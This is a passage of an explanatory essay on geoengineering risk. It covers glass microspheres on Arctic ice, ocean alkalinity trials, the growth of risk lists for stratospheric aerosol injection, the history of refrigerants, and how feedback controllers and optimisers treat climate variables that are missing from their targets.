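(The last column assumes that the glass still reflects 43 percent and lets the rest through.)

Microspheres that absorb 10 percent of sunlight darken any surface with an albedo above 0.61. Snow covers most Arctic sea ice in spring, when the sun returns. The thin, dark ice that would benefit forms mainly in autumn and winter, when there is little sunlight to reflect. Webster and Warren analyzed eight types of surface, month by month, and concluded that the microspheres would warm the Arctic overall. Microspheres could brighten dark pools of meltwater, but in the Minnesota test the wind blew them to the edge of the pond. Even if they absorbed no sunlight, cooling the Arctic would take about 360 million tons of them every year.

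The project replied in March 2025. Strawa, Olinger and colleagues (2025) reported in *Application of Hollow Glass Microspheres in the Arctic Ocean* that the glass absorbed only about 2.5 percent in new measurements. According to Ocean Visions, this raises the break-even albedo to between 0.76 and 0.81. Arctic Ice Project (2025) added that several field tests had brightened ice and delayed its melting, and that applying the critics' method to accurate measurements suggested the microspheres could cool the region.

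In their November *Reply to Comment by Strawa et al. (2025) on Webster and Warren*, Warren and Webster (2025) noted the lower absorption but pointed to a different problem. In field tests, microspheres raise the albedo of bare ice by at least 0.1 less than models predict, whichever absorption value the models use. The Minnesota pond fits this pattern, with a measured albedo of 0.36 where the formula gives 0.47 or 0.48. In a later model of the Beaufort Gyre, north of Alaska, microspheres increased the Arctic's total ice area by 38 percent, but if the model overstates the brightening, it will also overstate the ice area.

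The project seems to have been right about the absorption, and its critics were right that glass on snow doesn't help. The net effect on the Arctic remains uncertain. Years into the work, people were still arguing about whether the intervention would achieve its goal or do the opposite, apart from any side effects.

### Feeding glass to copepods

The project had recognised from the start that putting a powder into the sea might harm marine life. *Is it possible to reflect sunlight to save the Arctic?* (Throne-Holst and Farkas, 2025) describes how the project asked SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, to investigate about five years before the project closed. The list of constraints therefore already included harm to wildlife in general terms, and the experiments made it specific enough to check.

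*Effects of hollow glass microspheres on cold-water pelagic copepods and fish* (2025) covers cod and *Calanus finmarchicus*, a copepod that many northern fish and whales depend on. *Effects of hollow glass microspheres on the benthic and benthopelagic organisms* (2025) covers the blue mussel and a worm that lives in sediment.

| Animal | Dose of microspheres | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
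| Juvenile copepods | 1–100 mg per litre | 17 days | Less stored fat, lower survival |
| Copepod larvae | 1–100 mg per litre | Larval development | No deaths or developmental effects; some at 1,000 mg per litre |
| Worms | 1, 10 and 100 mg per gram of sediment | 42 days | Normal survival, but altered growth and development at the two higher doses |
| Adult mussels | 1, 10 and 100 mg per litre | 10 days | Normal survival, condition and feeding; a slight change in blood cells at high doses of glass coated in microbes |

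Cod larvae also swallowed the glass, but the researchers need more information to say whether it affects their growth.

The microspheres caused no rapid poisoning. Adult copepods swallowed them and soon excreted them, but juveniles were harmed when they had to keep filtering glass along with their food for more than two weeks, which seems to have drained their energy. A standard acute test lasting two or three days would probably have missed this. A copepod's value to predators is mostly its fat, so thinner copepods could affect fish, seabirds and whales even if copepod numbers held up, though nobody has tested this.

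*Modelling the fate of Hollow Glass Microspheres deployed for Arctic sea ice* (2026) estimates the concentrations that Arctic animals would encounter. For 70 grams of glass per square metre spread over a large area, it predicts about 5 milligrams per litre at the surface and less than 1 at a depth of 25 metres. For a field trial on a 20-square-kilometre ice floe, it predicts around 0.5 milligrams per litre after five days. The paper concludes that harm to copepods is likely in both cases, at a time of year when Arctic waters are full of life.

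This conclusion is stronger for a large deployment than for a trial. The trial figure is half the lowest dose in the 17-day copepod experiment. The 2018 proposal's figure of 300,000 tonnes over 25,000 square kilometres is only 12 grams per square metre. If concentrations fell in proportion to the amount of glass, the surface would have just under 1 milligram per litre, slightly below the tested range. The margin is therefore narrower than the paper's wording suggests, though this doesn't make the glass safe, since the effects may well continue at lower doses.

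### Two versions of the closing statement

The Arctic Ice Project announced in January 2025 that it was shutting down. SRM360's *The Arctic Ice Project Shuts Down* quotes the announcement as it read then: "recent ecotoxicological tests have revealed potential risks to the Arctic food chain", and Climate Home News' *Arctic geoengineering experiment shuts down over environmental risks* quotes the same phrase about the food chain. In this version of the announcement, the board decided to close because of the test results, scepticism about geoengineering, resistance to putting new materials in the Arctic Ocean, and a shortage of money.

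The statement now on the Arctic Ice Project's website, *A Final Chapter*, no longer mentions the food chain. It says the laboratory tests showed that "further study is needed to reach definitive conclusions". The board's main reasons no longer include the test results and are now chiefly about funding, which scepticism and resistance made harder to find.

Both versions could be accurate, since the tests found a risk and also left questions open. But someone who read only the later version might reasonably conclude that a promising project had run out of money, and might try it again. The published experiments fit the earlier version better. SINTEF's researchers wrote in February 2025 that the microspheres were likely to come into contact with key Arctic species and harm them, and Kerry Nickols of Ocean Visions told SRM360 that the glass had more potential to harm marine ecosystems than to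 restore them.

Some people had objected long before the tests. Panganga Pungowiyi of the Indigenous Environmental Network told Climate Home News that the project had dismissed Indigenous communities' concerns about harmful materials. The objectors hadn't predicted that juvenile copepods would lose fat, but they were right that the materials could do harm. The project still deserves credit for paying for tests that could rule out its own idea, and for stopping before it had treated any large area.

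### Adding alkali to the Gulf of Maine

Ocean alkalinity enhancement adds an alkali to seawater, which converts some of the dissolved carbon dioxide into bicarbonate and lets the water absorb more from the air. This direct chemical change is easier to predict than a plankton bloom, but plankton and larvae still have to live in the altered water.

In August 2025 the LOC-NESS project, led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), ran the first such trial with a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The team released sodium hydroxide and a red dye about 50 miles off Massachusetts over six hours, then followed the patch for four days with a research ship, underwater vehicles, drifting instruments and satellites. LOC-NESS's *Ocean trial finds no evidence of harm to marine life* (2026) reports that the team released 65,000 litres and removed up to 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide.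 The pH at the site rose from 7.95 to 8.3, according to e-mc2.gr's *Testing the waters*, and it returned to normal about when the team expected.

WHOI's *Preliminary results from the first EPA-permitted ocean alkalinity enhancement (OAE) field trial* (2026) reports no significant differences between the inside and outside of the patch in anything the biologists measured. They counted bacteria, plant plankton, dying cells, animal plankton, fish larvae and lobster larvae, and measured chlorophyll and how well the plankton were photosynthesising. Earlier laboratory tests on *Calanus finmarchicus*, the same copepod that SINTEF used, had also found no effect of higher pH.

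This is better biological monitoring than most of the iron trials had, and it's good evidence that a release of this size did no obvious damage. It is weaker evidence about a programme that kept adding alkali for months. According to WHOI's summary, biological effects in the laboratory depend on concentration and length of exposure, and the patch lasted only about five days. Larval counts also don't show whether the survivors grew more slowly. Rachel Davitt, a doctoral student at Rutgers University who helped lead the biological work, qualified the finding, saying there was no significant impact "using the metrics we measured".

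The team didn't measure direct effects on larger animals, and effects on fisheries remain uncertain. National Fisherman's *Gulf of Maine sees first open water ocean alkalinity enhancement field trial* reports that fishers raised objections during the year before the release and that one of their observers went along. A two-year WHOI laboratory study has now begun to test whether the treatment could harm the larvae of lobsters and of tautog, a coastal fish (Idlebrook 2026, *Seeking new ways to lower Gulf of Maine acidity*).

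## Does adding each newly found harm to the list close the gap?

When an intervention causes a harm that nobody listed, people can add it to the list for next time. If the number of harms is finite, the list should eventually be complete. Two histories help test this idea. Scientists have been proposing ways to cool the planet, and slowly listing the risks, since 1965. Chemical companies have replaced the gases in refrigerators three times since the 1930s, each time with more harms to avoid.

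### From Johnson's advisers to Crutzen

In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson received *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution from the President's Science Advisory Committee, with an appendix on carbon dioxide. The appendix proposed spreading small, floating, reflective particles over large areas of ocean and estimated that a 1 percent change in reflectivity would cost about $500 million a year. It also proposed studying whether seeding high cirrus clouds could counteract carbon dioxide, in a passage that Weather Modification History quotes. These few paragraphs mention the cost and a possible added benefit, fewer hurricanes, but no side effects.

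In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested putting sulphate in the stratosphere, the method now called SAI. In 1977 he calculated one side effect, the extra acid falling to the ground, and found it would be negligible next to ordinary air pollution. The idea attracted little attention outside a small group of scientists until August 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, published an editorial about it. He was frustrated that governments were not cutting emissions. In the editorial he discussed ozone loss and whiter skies as well as the cooling.

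That November, NASA sponsored a meeting on managing sunlight. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, had 20 objections before a colleague finished explaining the plan, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *The Anti-Greenhouse Gas?*. He published them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2008 and has revised them several times since.

### Robock's lists

| List | Risks or concerns | Changes from the list above |
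|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | |
| 2014 | 26 | Nine added, three dropped |
| 2016 | 27 | One added |
| 2020 | 28 | One restored |

The first 20 items on the list included drought, ozone loss, continued ocean acidification, military use and disagreement over who sets the temperature. *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (Robock, 2014) added harm to astronomy, stargazing, satellite measurements, aircraft and passive solar heating. The other additions were changes in the atmosphere's electrical properties and in the chemistry of the lower atmosphere, conflict between countries, and sunburn, since people may protect themselves less when sunlight is diffuse.

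Volcanic eruptions prompted some of the additions. Scientists had observed ten of the 26 risks after eruptions, including four of the nine new ones (astronomy, stargazing, satellites and aircraft). Climate models probably prompted the next addition. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Smoke and mirrors are not the solution to global warming* gave "at least 27 reasons" in 2016, and Robock's slides in *Risks from Geoengineering (Solar Radiation Management)* show that the extra one was continued melting of ice sheets. The tropics have more sunlight to block than the poles, so in the models a uniform dimming that holds the average temperature steady still leaves the Arctic warming.

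Entries also came off the list. Robock had listed cost in 2008, but later estimates suggested that aircraft could deliver a million tonnes of sulphur for a few billion dollars a year, cheap enough that cost would not prevent it if the world wanted to do it. Cirrus clouds, proposed as a tool in 1965, were listed as a risk in 2008 because nobody knew whether extra ones would warm or cool the planet. They were off the list by 2014. Acid rain was also dropped after a 2009 modelling study that Robock worked on found too little extra acid to harm most ecosystems. It was back in one version of the list in Robock (2019), in *Stratospheric Sulfur Geoengineering*, which brought the total to 28.

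The list gained nine new risks between 2008 and 2014 and only one in the next six years, but this slowdown doesn't show that it is nearly complete. It is one scientist's list, and researchers have since found effects that none of its 28 entries clearly covers. The January 2026 version of *Publications by Alan Robock on climate intervention (geoengineering)* includes a 2022 paper on how SAI could shift malaria risk between developing countries and a 2025 paper on less nutritious crops. The crop effect is easy to miss. Extra carbon dioxide tends to lower the protein content of crops, while warming tends to raise it, and SAI would remove the warming but leave the carbon dioxide.

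Every version of the list includes "unexpected consequences", which is honest but too vague to count as a listed effect.

The total is also little help in judging whether SAI is a good idea. Robock (2020) reminded colleagues not to compare benefits and risks by counting them, because the first benefit on the list, less global warming, might or might not outweigh everything else. In his recent lists, the prospect of SAI appears both as a risk, because it could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and as a benefit, because it could strengthen them.

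### Pinatubo's late results

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled for a couple of years. Supporters of SAI have often treated the eruption as a successful natural trial.

The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo was about as well observed as an accidental global experiment could be at the time, but some of its effects took more than 15 years to find because somebody first had to think of looking for them. In 2007, researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research reported that rainfall, soil moisture and river flow had fallen in many regions after the eruption. In 2009, one study reported that Californian power plants that focus direct sunlight had produced 34 percent less electricity in the summer of 1992. Another 2009 study estimated that plants had taken up an extra billion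 tonnes of carbon in 1992 because diffuse light reaches more of their leaves, a benefit that people had also missed.

Other effects of SAI could not have appeared in 1991, because an eruption injects sulphur only once. If aircraft kept adding sulphur, much of it would settle on existing particles and enlarge them. Larger particles reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner. Robock wrote in a 2014 chapter that a given amount of cooling might therefore need ten times as much sulphur or more, if it were possible at all. Any harm that increases with the amount of sulphur would also be greater.

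### Termination shock

Termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow a sudden end to SAI, was number 10 on Robock's first list.

The 2014 chapter describes an experiment with 11 climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year, enough to warm the planet by about 1°C over 50 years, or 0.02°C a year. The modellers dimmed the sun to cancel this warming, then restored full sunlight in year 50. Temperatures then rose at up to ten times the earlier rate, or 0.2°C a year. At that rate, a degree of warming takes five years instead of fifty, which leaves much less time to adapt, for example by moving crops or rebuilding drains.

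Operators could avoid the shock by phasing SAI out slowly, but Robock doubts that they would always be able to. After a terrible drought or flood, people might blame the programme and demand that it end at once, whether or not it was responsible. After an accidental interruption, restarting within several months would prevent the shock, so a sensible programme would keep spare aircraft, preferably in several countries.

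Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, ask what could stop the spares from flying as well. They don't think any known direct effect of SAI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population and disrupts critical systems. They worry more about a separate disaster that disables SAI and makes it hard to restart:

- A solar storm as large as the one in 1859 could arrive with less than a day's warning. It could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics in many countries together, and repairs might take months or years.
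- Smoke from a nuclear war would cool a planet that SAI was already cooling. If the war also ended the injections, the masked warming would come later, in what Tang and Kemp call "global frost followed by global furnace".
- A pandemic much worse than COVID-19 could leave governments without the staff, the money or the trust in each other to keep going.
- A large volcanic eruption would force operators to cut injections within weeks, and perhaps to increase them in the other hemisphere. Tang and Kemp consider this a smaller danger.

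Tang and Kemp's argument is about what is plausible, and they give no probabilities. They also accept that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, since the size of the shock depends on how much warming SAI is masking. But they are right about the limits of backup equipment. It protects against independent failures, whereas a solar storm or a nuclear war could hit the main fleet and the backups together.

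Each part of these scenarios was familiar. Robock had written in 2008 that a technological, social or political crisis could halt the injections, and other researchers had discussed nuclear war and pandemics as possible causes. But Tang and Kemp found no earlier work on solar storms and SAI. The number of possible combinations grows as quickly for risks as for species, so it isn't surprising that nobody had worked through them all.

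### Four generations of refrigerants

SAI threatens ozone partly because of an earlier mistake, the release of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which supplied most of the chlorine in the stratosphere. SAI particles provide surfaces on which chlorine compounds change into forms that destroy ozone.

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues identified a CFC that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated both properties in 1930 by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs met the safety requirements of the day because they hardly react with anything.

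For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the reactions, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1973 James Lovelock and his colleagues, who had measured a CFC over the Atlantic, wrote that such gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger to ozone a year later. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

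The main long-term replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which became the standard gas in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to phase HFCs down as well.

Many manufacturers then moved to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have a double bond that makes them break down quickly, so they cause very little warming themselves. HFO-1234yf, now common in new cars, lasts less than two weeks in the air. Nearly all of it turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), and because the two molecules weigh almost the same, a tonne of leaked refrigerant makes about a tonne of TFA. Rain carries the TFA into rivers, soil and crops. No known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate,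 and ordinary water treatment doesn't remove it.

Scientists still disagree about how much harm TFA does. The United Nations panel that assesses the environmental effects of ozone depletion concluded in 2022 that TFA from refrigerants posed minimal risk to people and ecosystems up to 2100. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 that such reassurances give too little weight to how long TFA lasts, since concentrations are rising in rain, drinking water and plants, and people could not reverse the build-up if it proved harmful. In 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, largely because high doses had caused malformations in unborn rabbits. Those doses were far above what people get from water, so the findings are more a reason for concern about rising concentrations than evidence of harm today.

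Like HFOs, some pesticides and older refrigerants break down into TFA. Lucy Hart and colleagues at Lancaster University estimated in 2026 that CFC replacements and anaesthetic gases had deposited about a third of a million tonnes of TFA between 2000 and 2022, mostly from long-lived gases that will keep producing it for decades.

Each new requirement pushed chemists towards a particular kind of molecule, which then caused the next problem. Avoiding toxic and flammable gases favoured unreactive ones, which also last a long time in the air. Requiring a short life in the air shifted concern from the gas to its breakdown products. The gaps in the list were therefore not random, and a reviewer could have asked at each stage what problems the favoured property might cause.

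Of the three harms, though, only ozone loss was a surprise. Scientists knew that HFCs were greenhouse gases before most of the world adopted them, and governments included them in the Kyoto climate agreement in 1997. Researchers were also studying TFA from refrigerants in the 1990s, well before HFOs reached the market. These harms were on somebody's list but missing from the requirements that decided which gas to use. In that situation, the remedy is to include known harms in the decision, which takes less imagination than discovering new ones.

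Adding harms to the list one at a time also did a lot of good. Per kilogram, HFC-134a causes roughly an eighth of the warming of the CFC it replaced, and HFO-1234yf causes less than a thousandth of the warming of HFC-134a. Ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Engineers who want to avoid TFA can use propane, carbon dioxide or ammonia. Propane burns and ammonia is poisonous, so some of the original dangers return. But engineers now have better equipment and ninety years of experience managing them.

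### Estimating what is still unseen

There is a simple way to estimate how incomplete a record is. Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose people have recorded N cases and sorted them into kinds, and N₁ of the cases are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is

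N₁ / N.

Suppose a regulator has logged 60 harms from one type of intervention, and 12 of them are each the only recorded harm of their kind. The chance that the next harm is of a new kind is about 12/60, or 20 percent.

This works because hiding one of the 60 records at random imitates the arrival of a new harm. Twelve of the records have no other of the same kind, so the hidden harm would be new to a regulator who had only the other 59 records 12 times out of 60. If the next harm comes from the same source as the first 60, its chance of being new should be about the same. With so few records, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. If the regulator eventually had 600 records and only six were one of a kind, the estimate would fall to 1 percent, and the list would deserve a good deal of trust.

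For a new type of intervention, N is zero and the formula gives 0/0. A regulator could borrow records from other interventions, but this assumes that the new one does harm in the same ways. Sixty years of records on insects released against weeds would have contained nothing about stratospheric chemistry. Robock's list can't replace the missing records either. Because a list names each item only once, the formula would give 28/28 for its 28 entries, meaning that the next harm is certain to be new.

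The estimate has other weaknesses even where records exist. It covers only harms that somebody detects, so a regulator who never tests seawater for toxins could get a reassuringly low estimate. It also depends on how people sort the cases, since a broad category such as "harm to wildlife" hides many new kinds of harm. And it gives a new kind of harm the same weight whether it is leaf damage or the loss of the ozone layer.

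### Where lists do fill up

Commercial aviation is probably the best case for adding items one by one. Investigators examine nearly every serious accident, and regulators turn what they find into new requirements for aircraft, crews and maintenance. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts account for some of this improvement, but flying probably could not have become about 39 times safer if the industry had kept running into unlisted dangers at the old rate.

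Weed control followed a similar path, and the share of unpredicted attacks fell. Both fields have had many similar cases, each small enough for the field to survive a failure, and people investigated the failures afterward.

New technology can still cause unexpected harm in a field like this. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a new automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had considered that the system might activate wrongly, but misjudged how pilots would cope. Regulators grounded the model, and airlines used other aircraft until Boeing had fixed it.

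Researchers would have few cases comparable to SAI to learn from. The only large eruptions since 1960 are Agung, El Chichón and Pinatubo. A 30-year programme would not produce 30 independent cases, because each year would begin with the particles, accumulated carbon dioxide and altered ecosystems left from the year before.

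## What happens when a climate controller is given a short list of targets?

Modellers can simulate the same decades of SAI many times under different instructions, which nobody can do with a real programme. Many of these simulations use a controller, a program that compares the simulated climate with a few targets once a year and adjusts the injections. The controller responds only to variables that have targets, so the runs give an idea of what happens to unlisted variables when the list is short and the controller meets its targets closely.

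### Three targets and four latitudes

*Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller with three temperature targets: the global average, the difference between the two hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Its designers chose the hemispheric target because cooling one hemisphere more than the other shifts the tropical rain belt, and the equator-to-pole target because simpler schemes overcool the tropics and undercool the poles.

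The simulated programme injects sulphur dioxide at 15° and 30° in each hemisphere. Particles mostly stay in the hemisphere where they start and drift towards its pole. Injecting more in the north therefore cools the north more, and injecting at 30° rather than 15° cools the high latitudes more.

After each simulated year, the controller first corrects the global average, then the difference between hemispheres, then the difference between equator and poles. Each correction follows the same rule:

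new setting = planned setting + k × (this year's error) + k × (sum of the errors so far)

The controller starts with a setting based on a forecast, then adds one correction for the current error and another for the accumulated error. If the planet stays 0.1°C too warm for three years, the first correction stays the same but the second triples. Because the response to a persistent error keeps growing, the forecast can be fairly poor. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) recommends feedback for this reason, since measurements can make up for errors in a model. But feedback corrects only the variables that have targets, not those left off the list.

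The Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) used this controller in 20 simulations of a future with very high emissions. By 2075–2095, the controller was offsetting about 4°C of warming, enough to make termination shock a serious danger. It met the first two targets but cancelled only about 80 percent of the change in the third. Aircraft can add particles but not remove them, so shifting the cooling towards the poles also increases the total cooling. The third target had the lowest priority, so the controller relaxed it first.

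### What the other variables did

Lee and colleagues compared GLENS with two new sets of targets in the same climate model. In the table, 100 percent means the injections exactly cancelled the change due to warming, and a higher number means they overcorrected. Asterisks mark the variables that had targets.

| | GLENS | Temperature, rain belt and sea ice | Rainfall, rain belt and sea ice |
|---|---|---|---|
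| Global temperature | about 100%* | 97%* | 71% |
| Difference between hemispheres | about 100%* | 98% | 68% |
| Difference between equator and poles | about 80%* | 68% | 65% |
| Global rainfall | about 140% | 148% | 99–101%* |
| Position of the tropical rain belt | about 150% | 99%* | 95–105%* |
| September Arctic sea ice | over 100% | 108%* | 81%* |

Warming increases global rainfall. GLENS reduced rainfall by about 140 percent of that increase, which left the world with less rain than it had at the start.

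The second temperature target was there to protect the rain belt, but the controller met that target and still pushed the belt about 50 percent too far. The average overshoot is small, roughly 20 kilometres, because the belt moves only about 0.09 degrees of latitude per degree of warming in this model. But GLENS also reduced rainfall over northern India and the Amazon.

Giving the rain belt its own target fixed its position. Northern India then became wetter instead of drier, but the Amazon dried even more than in GLENS. Some unlisted variables still did well. With targets for temperature, the rain belt and sea ice, the controller restored 98 percent of the difference between hemispheres, even though that difference was no longer a target.

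Lee and colleagues deliberately didn't combine these percentages into an overall score, because that would require deciding how much each goal matters.

### Why dimming the Sun can't restore both temperature and rainfall

The right-hand column of the table shows that meeting a rainfall target left 29 percent of the warming in place. Bala, Duffy and Taylor (2007), in *Impact of Geoengineering Schemes on the Global Hydrological Cycle*, explain why. They simulated a normal climate, one with doubled carbon dioxide, one with sunlight reduced by 1.8 percent, and one with both changes.

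Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 2.42°C and increased global rainfall by 3.7 percent, or 1.53 percent per degree. Reducing sunlight cooled the planet by almost the same amount but cut rainfall by 5.8 percent, or 2.42 percent per degree. (It's a coincidence that 2.42 appears twice.)

Suppose carbon dioxide has warmed the planet by 2°C, and people dim the Sun enough to cool it by D degrees. If the effects simply add up, then

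temperature change = 2 − D

rainfall change = (1.53 × 2) − (2.42 × D) percent

| Cooling from dimming (D) | Remaining warming | Change in global rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 2°C | +3.1% |
| 1.26°C | 0.74°C | 0 |
| 1.6°C | 0.4°C | −0.8% |
| 2°C | 0°C | −1.8% |

D must be 2 to restore the temperature but 1.26 to restore the rainfall, so no single value does both. In this example, restoring the rainfall cancels 63 percent of the warming, fairly close to the 71 percent that Lee and colleagues found in a different model.

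The effects don't add exactly, so summing them predicts the direction of the combined change more reliably than its size. The results of Bala and colleagues' separate runs sum to a 2.1 percent fall in rainfall, but when they made both changes together, rainfall fell by 1.7 percent.

Extra carbon dioxide mainly heats the air, while sunlight mainly heats the surface. When people reduce sunlight to offset the warming from carbon dioxide, the surface temperature can return to normal while the surface still receives less energy than before. The surface then loses less heat through evaporation, so less rain falls. Bala and colleagues used a simplified ocean, but this reasoning doesn't depend on its details. *Global warming without global mean precipitation increase?* reaches the same conclusion about global average rainfall after comparing many models.

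Regional changes can be much larger. *The Hydrological Impact of Geoengineering in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)* (Tilmes, Fasullo and colleagues, 2013) compared climate models and found that the largest reduction in rainfall over land at northern mid-latitudes ranged from 1 to 16 percent, depending on the model. The experiment was extreme, with carbon dioxide at four times its pre-industrial level. Less rain doesn't always mean drier soil, because evaporation falls too.

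Choosing where to dim the Sun can partly avoid the conflict. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, found that injecting at 60° north and 60° south in spring nearly restores both global temperature and global rainfall. It does this by leaving the tropics, where most rain falls, too warm. Local temperatures therefore still differ considerably from those of the earlier climate. No strategy that met both targets could also meet a target for either temperature difference, the rain belt or Arctic sea ice.

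### How many targets can the injections meet?

If three targets leave problems, people could add more targets and inject at more latitudes. How far this can go depends on SAI's degrees of freedom, the number of independent response patterns its controls can produce. Injecting at 31° north hardly adds a degree of freedom if aircraft already inject at 30°.

Zhang, MacMartin and colleagues (2022), in *How large is the design space for stratospheric aerosol geoengineering?*, estimated this number with one climate model. They started with 29 ways to inject, each at a particular latitude and either in one season or all year. They represented each resulting aerosol layer, by latitude and month, as a vector and measured the angles between the vectors. The vectors for spring injections at 60° and 45° north are only 12° apart, so the two injections are nearly the same control. The vectors for injections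 at 60° north and 60° south are 84° apart.

They then looked for small sets of injections that could be combined to imitate all the others. With the best set of four, the worst imitation was still 26° off. To decide whether this was close enough, they used earlier simulations to relate angles to differences in climate. They counted two strategies as different if 20 years of data would show a difference in temperature or rainfall on more than 5 percent of the Earth's surface. By this standard, the largest acceptable angle is about 24° divided by the cooling in degrees Celsius.

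At 1°C of cooling the limit is 24°, so four injections narrowly fail and the estimate is six. At 1.5°C the limit is 16° and the estimate is eight. The estimate rises with cooling because stronger cooling makes the differences between strategies easier to detect.

A simple example shows why a longer list of independent targets can't be met. Suppose a controller has two settings, x and y, and three targets:

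x + y = 10

x − y = 2

x + 2y = 12

The first two targets require x = 6 and y = 4. The third quantity is then 14 instead of its target of 12, and the controller has nothing left to adjust. It could spread the error across all three targets, but it couldn't eliminate it. Similarly, six useful controls can meet more than six independent targets only by luck.

In practice the limit can be lower. Brody and colleagues let an optimiser combine injections at seven latitudes. It came very close to meeting five targets together (the three temperature targets, the rain belt and Arctic sea ice), with errors smaller than natural variability. When they added global rainfall as a sixth target, the optimiser could not meet all six, even with seven controls. Removing injection at the equator hardly changed the results, and they suggest that there may be fewer than six to eight degrees of freedom.

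A difference confined to four percent of the Earth's surface, an area larger than Russia, wouldn't meet the standard for a useful difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could still be important to the people affected.

Differences between strategies are also slow to show up. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) tested whether a statistical classifier could use yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and sea ice to distinguish five feedback-controlled strategies with the same global temperature target. The classifier could not confidently identify the strategy from one year of data until roughly a decade or more had passed. A country that suspected it would have fared better under a different strategy might have to wait that long for good evidence.

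### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and learns which actions score well. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposes using this method to set the amount of aerosol in each of 73 latitude bands. In the simplest version, the score would depend on whichever place had the worst combined change in temperature and rainfall. This would protect every region, but only against changes in those two variables. Winds spread the particles, so most of the 73 controls would probably be redundant.

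Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, later tried the technique in a simplified climate model with seven latitude bands. They doubled carbon dioxide abruptly and penalised the program for changes in temperature and in rainfall minus evaporation. After 34 simulations of 30 years each, the penalty had fallen from about 400 to 99, compared with 124 for the best strategy they tried with uniform, constant aerosol.

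A score like this can reward a program for suppressing natural swings in the weather, because they also move the climate away from its average. Quan and colleagues expected this problem and based the score on five-year averages. That prevented large changes in natural variability, although in one task the program still reduced it slightly.

Quan and colleagues also tested starting injections only after the planet had warmed by a further 1.5°C. The program, whose score did not reward caution, learned to start with about one and a half times as much aerosol as it used later, because this cools the planet faster. The researchers warn that it would be hard to increase the dose that quickly while also testing the technology.

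### Targeting an average or a pattern

In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) compared two objectives that sound almost the same. They used an atmospheric model that can calculate how a small change in each control would affect the result, without a separate simulation for every control. They warmed the ocean surface by 4°C everywhere, then let an optimiser cool it in five bands, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° in each hemisphere. The aim was to return air temperatures over land to normal.

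The calculation becomes unreliable after about two weeks because weather is chaotic. The optimiser therefore chose the best cooling for the next eight days, ran the model forward, and then chose again. It did this 91 times to cover two years.

Let d be the difference from the normal temperature at each place on land. The first objective was to minimise

(average of d)²

and the second was to minimise

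(average of d)² + ½ × (variance of d across the land).

If half the land is 3°C too hot and the other half is 3°C too cold, the first objective records no error at all. The second records an error of 4.5. (Both also included small penalties for strong cooling and for sudden changes.)

| | Average objective | Pattern objective |
|---|---|---|
| Average land warming removed | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Ocean cooling at the equator | 4.4°C | 3.2°C |
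| Ocean cooling at 45° south | 1.6°C | 3.8°C |
| Reduction in squared error of the land temperature pattern | 12-fold | 27-fold |
| Equatorial rainfall | A deficit about as large as the excess that warming had caused | Close to normal |

The first strategy did slightly better on average land temperature, but it concentrated its cooling on the equator, beneath the tropical rain belt, and dried the belt out. The second strategy used about 10 percent more cooling and spread it more evenly. It also cut the squared error in rainfall over land roughly tenfold, even though rainfall wasn't in its objective. Evaporation and humidity recovered even more fully.

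An objective can therefore protect variables it omits, if they depend closely enough on the ones it includes. The theorem on unmentioned attributes assumes that an optimiser can give up any one attribute to gain another. Here the optimiser had only five controls, and it couldn't change rainfall much without changing the temperature pattern.

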